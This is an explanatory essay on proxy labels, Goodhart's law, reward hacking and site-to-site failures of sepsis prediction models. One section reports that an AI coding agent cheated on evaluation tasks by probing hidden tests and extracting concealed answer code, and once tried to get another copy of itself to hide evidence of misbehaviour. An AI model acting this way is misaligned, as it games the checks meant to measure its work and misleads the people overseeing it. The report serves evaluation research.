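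Sepsis-3 and ASE also rely partly on what clinicians did, since both use blood cultures or antibiotics to date the start of sepsis. As with the London model, a patient whose infection nobody suspected may count as a non-case. Dutta and colleagues tested whether the model was only registering doctors' suspicions, and the results were mixed. Performance on Sepsis-3 did not fall when they discarded the predictions made after staff had ordered cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they discarded those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test for severe illness, the AUROC fell to 0.75, although precision improved.

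### Outcomes that already include the treatment

Even a label as hard to dispute as death can mislead, because it depends partly on the treatment patients received. In a well-known warning, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors treated asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively.

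Acting on such a prediction is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that under ordinary care 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die, compared with 12% of other pneumonia patients, and that intensive care reduces the asthmatics' rate to 8%. If hospitals give all asthmatics intensive care and everyone else ordinary care, their records will show death rates of 8% for asthmatics and 12% for the others. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that asthmatics are less likely to die, as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a hospital then uses the prediction to decide who can go home, it will withdraw the treatment that made the prediction true, and the asthmatics' death rate will rise back towards 20%.

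Testing the model on more past patients would not reveal the problem, because their doctors followed the same practice. Deleting asthma from the inputs might not help either, since an inhaler prescription carries much of the same information. The label records who died given the care they received, but the hospital needs to know who would die without that care. Caruana's remedy was to use models whose learned patterns people can read. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score would recognise the mistake at once. The remedy depends on someone with the right knowledge reading the pattern, though, and a less familiar error might look plausible.

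### Why the highest scores disappoint

Even a proxy with no bias against any group will mislead people who select for high scores. This general idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this can happen. The simplest is purely statistical, and they regard it as unavoidable.

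Suppose a hospital wants to rank patients by their need, *V*, but has only a score, *U*, which also contains random noise, *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*.

Suppose a patient's score is the sum of their need, *V*, and noise, *X*, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance. If the patient scores 4, the need and the noise add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, each has an expected value of 2, so the patient's expected need is half the score.

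If the variances differ, the expected need of a patient who scores *u* is

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

When the noise has three times the variance of the need, a patient who scores 4 has an expected need of only 1. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the variances. Selecting on the score is still worthwhile, because a patient who scores 6 has a higher expected need than one who scores 4.

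That reassurance depends on how rare extreme noise is. If need and noise are normally distributed with variances of 1, a need of 2 and noise of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a need of 0 and noise of 4. Normal distributions thin out so fast that a high score is more likely to come from two moderate values than from one extreme value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much less rare, because the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

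The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares normally distributed need and noise with a case in which both densities are proportional to exp(−√|*x*|). In the second case, a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to split into 100 and 0 as into two 50s. The average need is still half the score, because need and noise have the same distribution, but most patients with that score will have either a very high need or almost none. If the noise has a heavier tail than the need, noise accounts for nearly all of the highest scores.

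A data-entry error can have much the same effect. Suppose 100,000 patients are scored on need plus noise, each with a variance of 1, and a misplaced decimal point adds 100 to the scores of 100 random patients. Without the errors, hardly anyone would score above 6. A hospital that chooses the top 100 will therefore choose the patients with the errors, whose average need is no higher than anyone else's. If it chooses the top 5,000 instead, the average need of those chosen will be higher, because 4,900 of them will have high scores without an error.

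*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the noise is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the cases above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the noise has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising with the threshold.

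Independence is the weakest assumption here. The error in the cost algorithm was systematic, because cost understated need for Black patients in particular. Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* object that proxies usually fail systematically, because they are reliable only in familiar conditions. Even light-tailed noise can then make high scores misleading. If middling cases have large errors and the best cases have none, a very high score will nearly always belong to a middling case. A hospital should therefore treat the formula for the normal distribution as a minimum warning about high scores, not a full correction.

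### When a system can act to raise its score

A risk model leaves the patients as they are, but a system trained on a reward can change the situation that the reward measures. In one older example, a program learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect bonus points and never finished the course. In another, people were training a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

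Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal definition. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, and *J*(*π*) is the average total reward that policy *π* earns. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, for which

*J*_true(*π*) < *J*_true(*π′*) and *J*_proxy(*π*) > *J*_proxy(*π′*).

Of the two policies, the one that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

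"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot has to make a fixed choice of rooms, the proxy is not hackable, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

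The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can vary its choice from day to day. Cleaning only the attic every day earns one proxy point a day and is worth one point a day to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day is worth 1.5 points a day to the owner but earns only half a proxy point, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose among all policies, including those that mix actions at random, a proxy reward is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A proxy that merely simplifies the true reward is therefore always hackable. Some useful simplifications are safe if the system is restricted to a finite list of policies.

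The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Its strict definition of a hackable reward counts any reversal between two policies, however small the reversal and however unlikely the system is to find those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking up to 2022.

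Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a more practical definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A hospital could apply the same idea by asking whether patients do worse than they did under the practice the system replaced.

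Neither definition explains why pursuing a partial objective should do active damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes the damage to limited resources. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's reward includes only some of them. Raising any attribute uses part of a shared budget, so the system eventually takes resources from the attributes its reward omits.

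They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the service starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can go below zero:

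| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A team that tested the service early would therefore have found that the reward worked well.

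The general theorem reaches the harsher conclusion that optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute will eventually make people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. This requires that each trade-off eventually stops being worthwhile, that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to do such harm, and that the system keeps optimising as far as it can. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* finds the result unsurprising, because in the model every improvement makes something else worse, whereas real changes sometimes improve several things at once. The objection is fair for a system with plenty of slack, but weaker for a hospital where every alert takes some of the same nurses' time.

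### An AI agent that cheated on its tests

AI coding agents provide a current example. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

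A computer scores such tasks by checking the result, so passing the check is a proxy for doing the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run on the same standard software.

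| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behaviour was the same in all of them. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the task as asked, but may understate what it could have done without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

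Another limitation is that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. The cheating rate also comes from coding tests, so it is not an estimate for other work. For someone who puts an agent in charge of a written procedure, the finding is mainly a reason to check how the agent reached its result, because the agent may pass a test without doing the job.

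### Comparing labels and auditing outcomes

Builders of prediction models can start with the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made, training the same model on several defensible labels and checking which patients each version selects. If the selected groups are nearly the same, the choice of label matters little. Otherwise, people who know the programme's purpose can examine the patients whom only some versions select.

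The researchers and the manufacturer of the cost algorithm tested this remedy directly. The manufacturer first repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two groups then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

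Some improvement in the test was to be expected, because it measured the gap in chronic conditions and the new label included a prediction of health. The test also looked at who would be selected, not at whether anyone became healthier. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a count of diagnoses will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, which is also one reason cost was misleading.

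An audit needs an outcome that is closer to the system's purpose than the label is. Obermeyer and colleagues could use blood pressure and laboratory results to confirm that Black patients were sicker at the same score. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records, which outside researchers seldom get. Even with full access, auditors find only the gaps they look for. If a hospital doesn't record which patients lack transport, nobody can check whether the algorithm underestimates their needs. Audits also become harder once a system is in use, because its alerts change the outcomes.

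### Limiting optimisation and learning from preferences

For systems that maximise a reward, developers can limit how far training moves them from a starting point that people already trust. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises

E[*U*(*π*)] − *β* · *D*_KL(*π*, *π*₀),

where *π*₀ is the original policy, *D*_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A higher *β* keeps the system closer to its original behaviour, at the price of giving up some real improvements.

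Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a language model finds an output that mistakenly earns a reward of one million. If it produces that output once in 100,000 times, its average reward rises by 10, while its behaviour hardly changes. The penalty is then tiny, and almost all the extra reward comes from the error. The two reward models they tested in 2024, one small and one medium-sized, looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those models but is weak evidence about current ones.

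Bounding the reward prevents this particular failure, much as rejecting impossible values would remove the misplaced decimal points from the hospital's ranking. A penalty that weighs large increases in the probability of rare behaviour more heavily can also help. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that limiting one such penalty, the chi-squared divergence, bounds the gap between proxy and true reward. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, this limit is so restrictive that it will probably be useful only if the original policy is already capable.

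Another approach is to learn the reward from people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. This spares designers from writing down everything they care about, but the labels record only what looks better to raters. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

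People can also correct the reward as problems appear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This result rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but doesn't guarantee improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the reward regularly can guarantee progress if each version covers the attributes that currently matter most and the system wastes no resources. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to notice and react.

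Corrections of this kind work only on problems that people can see. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. But in one of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if a later model shows much less cheating, it may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that tests before release cannot establish whether such a model cheats less or hides it better, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

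## Checking that the system fits the place where it will be used

A model can have a sensible label and a good test record and still fail at another hospital. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a sepsis model trained on American intensive care records, unchanged, to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The model's AUROC fell from 0.84 on American test cases to 0.67. Part of the drop may come from the label, because the Berlin records had no microbiology results and the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The model's inputs also included markers for missing measurements, which can reflect a hospital's testing habits more than its patients' health.

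### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Statisticians describe such differences with probabilities. Let *X* be the data a system receives about a patient, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. *P*(*X*) is how common each set of readings is, *P*(*Y*) is how common sepsis is, and *P*(*Y*|*X*) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with given readings.

In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. A hospital near a retirement community may see far more patients over 80 than the hospital that supplied the training data. An 85-year-old with a given temperature, blood pressure and white cell count has the same risk in both places. The model may still make more mistakes overall, because it learned from few patients of that age.

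In prevalence shift, *P*(*Y*) changes but *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. For example, sepsis may be five times as common in a regional hospital as in the smaller hospitals that send it infected patients, although its septic patients have the same kinds of readings as those elsewhere.

In concept shift, *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes for a reason other than a change in prevalence. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, while another hospital tests everyone who arrives. An order for the test is then evidence of sepsis at the first hospital but not at the second.

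Prevalence shift is the easiest to work out by hand. If a system has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a share *π* of patients have sepsis, then

positive predictive value = *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)).

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 1,000 patients give these results:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
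| Other patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The system separates septic patients from others equally well in both columns, so its AUROC is the same. False alarms hardly increase, but true alarms fall by four-fifths. A nurse would find half the alerts worth answering at one hospital but only one in seven at the other. A supplier's positive predictive value therefore means little without the prevalence.

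### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model may also do well in testing for a reason that has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic are the standard example. Many developers took images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that models trained this way relied on such differences and failed when tested in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists the features these models used, including side markers, annotations and image borders.

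Testing a model at a second hospital can expose a shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because the same shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that relies on recognising portable images will look accurate at both.

Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector models that each test for one suspected shortcut. If a detector can distinguish positive images from negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. They found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method can find only shortcuts that someone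 has built a detector for.

Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data may not settle which patterns a model should use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test cases but behave differently in use. They retrained models while changing only the random seed, a number that sets details such as the model's starting values. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed much more on harder ones, such as eye photographs from a type of camera not in the training data.

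The same could happen with sepsis. Suppose that at the training hospital, patients with low blood pressure nearly always get a lactate test. One copy of a model may rely on the blood pressure and another on the test order, and no evaluation at that hospital could show which copy relies on which. At a hospital that orders the test for everyone, only the copy that relies on blood pressure will still work. A good result for one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, including a copy that a hospital has retrained on its own patients.

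### Ways to adapt a model, and what they assume

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift. Developers count each old record more or less heavily according to how common such patients are at the new hospital, using the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_old(*x*).

Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the old records and 30% of the new hospital's patients. Each older patient's record gets a weight of 3, and every other record gets a weight of about 0.78. If the model is wrong for 20% of the older patients and 5% of the others, its error rate is 6.5% at the old hospital and an estimated 9.5% at the new one, based on the weighted records. Developers can use the same weights to retrain the model.

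Weighting takes little work because it needs no diagnoses from the new hospital. It assumes that the same readings carry the same risk in both places, and that the old records contain every kind of patient the new hospital sees. If the old records come from an adult hospital, for example, weighting cannot correct for the lack of children. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of records, which is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², so 1,000 records weighted as above are equivalent to about 690 equally weighted ones.

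Recalibration changes the stated risks and leaves the order of the patients alone. When only prevalence has changed, the correction is exact:

new odds = old odds × [*π*_new / (1 − *π*_new)] / [*π*_old / (1 − *π*_old)].

In the table above, at 10% prevalence, the odds that a flagged patient had sepsis were 80 to 90, or 0.89. Moving to 2% prevalence multiplies those odds by 0.18, giving 0.16, which is equivalent to the 14% probability in the table.

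If the stated risks are wrong for some other reason, developers can fit two numbers to local cases with known outcomes:

logit(*p*_new) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*_old),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Changing *a* moves every risk up or down, and changing *b* spreads the risks out or draws them together. This works only if the model still ranks patients well. Recalibration could make the stated risks in Berlin more accurate, but the AUROC would stay at 0.67.

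Local retraining can also handle concept shift, because the model learns how readings relate to disease at the new hospital. Retraining requires many local cases with reliable labels, and it depends on future patients resembling those cases. The retrained model also reproduces local doctors' mistakes.

Retraining doesn't always close the gap, either. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues describe an earlier sepsis study in which the AUROC was 0.84 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.76 elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a small local sample helped, but the model still performed better at the original hospitals. They add that fine-tuning takes expertise, staff and computing equipment that a small hospital may lack.

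### A limit on what unlabelled data can show

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), explains why a hospital can't settle the matter without diagnoses of its own. Let *e*_old(*h*) and *e*_new(*h*) be the shares of patients whom model *h* classifies wrongly at each hospital. Then

*e*_new(*h*) ≤ *e*_old(*h*) + *D* + *λ*.

Two models of the type the designers are considering may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other, and *D* is the largest such difference for any pair. *λ* is the lowest error, summed over both hospitals, that any single model of that type can achieve.

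To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the model with the lowest total error. At the new hospital, *h* can be wrong about a patient only if *h*\* is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most *D* higher than at the old hospital, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding *D* and these error rates gives the bound.

A hospital can estimate *D* from records without diagnoses, since the estimate needs only the models' predictions. To estimate *λ*, someone has to find out which local patients really had sepsis. If the same readings mean different things at the two hospitals, no single model can do well at both, so *λ* is large even when the patients' readings look identical.

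The bound is also too loose to clear a sepsis model for use. With an old error of 5%, *D* of 10% and *λ* of 3%, it guarantees an error of no more than 18%. But if 3% of patients have sepsis, a model that never flags anyone is wrong only 3% of the time. A model may do much better than the upper limit, so hospitals still have to measure its error.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings and discourages extreme weights. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's label counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. The label dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing practices vary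 between hospitals, and, as with the London model, the label left out sepsis that nobody noticed.

The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Such a score can look accurate when tested on old records while giving the doctor no new information, a problem researchers call label leakage.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

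Clinicians still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, said that Epic's own analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins and wasn't wrong.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then measured how much the timing mattered. They evaluated the same model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, counting orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate as signs of treatment.

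| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so the model's predictions mostly followed the doctors' actions. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor explains much of the poor result.

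Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than Epic's model had.

The first version's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very sick. A later meta-analysis, covered in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied that most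 of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can adapt to local data.

### Epic's second version at four health systems

The second version, released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had each tuned it first. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

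| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same encounters, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version was also better at predicting sepsis before doctors had recognized it. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

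The thresholds did not transfer between sites, though. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's.

Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences. At the 60% threshold, Michigan's specificity was 83%. If MetroHealth had differed from Michigan only in having less sepsis, its positive predictive value would have been about 6%, but it was 20% because specificity there was 96%. The textbook adjustment for prevalence would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients bring with them than those that develop in hospital, which are often more complex. The kind of patient therefore mattered more than the prevalence.

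Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded from the results patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, although some of them were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to notice.

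The alerts were also live during the study. They may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and so turned some flagged patients into confirmed cases. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Because every site had tuned the model, the study can't show how much the tuning helped.

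### Scoring by patient or by prediction

In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned second version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently from mid-August to the end of October 2024, covering 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The researchers evaluated the same scores by two methods.

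In the patient-level method, each hospitalisation counted once. The researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for septic patients, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. At an alert threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

In the prediction-level method, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

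Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. It ignores false alerts that septic patients set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had little time to reach a high score by chance, because their median stay was less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

The gap will not be this wide everywhere. In Berlin, taking each patient's highest score gave about the same AUROC as checking continuously. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, well above the Tufts result. The hospitals they studied had tuned the model. The Tufts team also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour, so scoring patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not raise the average.

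The prediction-level figures are more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to answer an alert, because they describe what happens after an alert at a given moment. The patient-level figures suit a decision made once per stay, such as putting someone on a watch list.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff receive fewer of them. When the Tufts researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They think the muting that followed early false alerts blocked later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

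### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models perform well at sites where they were not trained. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on hospital records from 2014 and 2015 in North Carolina. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at each department, even though the patients were different and the period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

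The task may have contributed to Sepsis Watch's higher AUROC. The test covered only the first 36 hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, so it left out most infections that develop in hospital. The label combined abnormal vital signs or white cell counts with organ damage and an order for a blood culture, so it depended less on billing or treatment than the label for Epic's first model. The researchers didn't run Epic's model on the same patients, so the higher AUROC doesn't prove that Sepsis Watch is better.

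The Ohio results also show why a hospital can't choose a system by AUROC alone. According to the study's preprint, the small department with the highest AUROC, 0.96, had the lowest positive predictive value when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases: 16%, compared with 20% to 24% at the other three. Raising that department's positive predictive value to 20% would have cut its sensitivity to 27%.

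The number of alerts depended heavily on the threshold. At the largest department, a very low threshold would have caught nearly every case but produced 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each true one. A higher threshold would have caught 84% of cases with 29 alerts a day. Elsewhere the preprint gives 7 alerts a day for the same department, at the same positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 76%. The 29 and 7 can't both be right if the alerts were counted in the same way, so a hospital planning its staffing would need to do its own count.

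### Running a silent trial

A hospital can get that count from a silent trial, in which the scores are hidden from staff, as they were at Mass General Brigham. A test on stored records can mislead because it may use laboratory results or diagnoses that staff entered hours after the system would have calculated the score. In a silent trial, the system can use only the data available at the time.

The trial should include every consecutive patient whom the system would cover in use. The results should also include patients it can't score, as the missing first-hour cases at Michigan show. The hospital should choose its definition of sepsis in advance and have clinicians review a sample of records, including some from patients who were neither flagged nor treated, to look for sepsis that everyone missed.

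How long the trial lasts should depend on the number of septic patients, not the number of scores. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 septic patients.

At the Tufts rate of 3.3%, that means about 11,200 hospitalisations, which the three hospitals would see in four weeks. A small hospital might need a year. Even a large hospital has reason to run the trial longer, because a trial that ends in October does not test the system in winter, when respiratory infections change the mix of patients.

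Checking subgroups takes even longer because each has fewer patients. The Tufts study included 77 Black patients with sepsis, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity for them only to within about 11 percentage points. The model's performance also varied widely with age. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged about a third of those over 69 and fewer than 1% of those under 34, but it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group. A hospital could set separate thresholds by age, or at least warn staff on geriatric wards to expect more false alarms.

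Valan and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which frontline clinicians check whether the flagged patients deserve review. The hospital should pick the threshold on one part of the data and confirm it on another, because a threshold tuned to one set of patients usually performs slightly worse on the next. It should then count alerts per shift, with any muting rule switched on. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 29 alerts a day at the largest Ohio department would take nearly five hours of a nurse's time.

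The hospital also needs to compare the time of each alert with the time of the first order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate, because an alert that comes after the order adds little. The useful measures are how many septic patients the system flagged before anyone had acted and how many alerts staff would have had to answer to find each one. If an older alert is already running, it will influence those orders, so the trial measures what the new system would add to the old one rather than to unaided care. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study could not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

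Before anyone looks at the results, the hospital should write down which results would stop it from putting the system into use. Once it has paid for the software and trained its staff, even a poor result can seem good enough. The rule might require that the system flag a minimum share of septic patients before treatment, that at least one alert in ten be correct, and that nurses have time to respond to the alerts. It also has to specify the scoring method. At Tufts, the system would meet the one-in-ten requirement at the patient level (14.5%) but not at the prediction level (4%).

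Nobody has established where these limits should be. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might balance useful warnings against alert fatigue. None of the sepsis models described here came near 60% at the thresholds tested, so a hospital that required it would reject them all.

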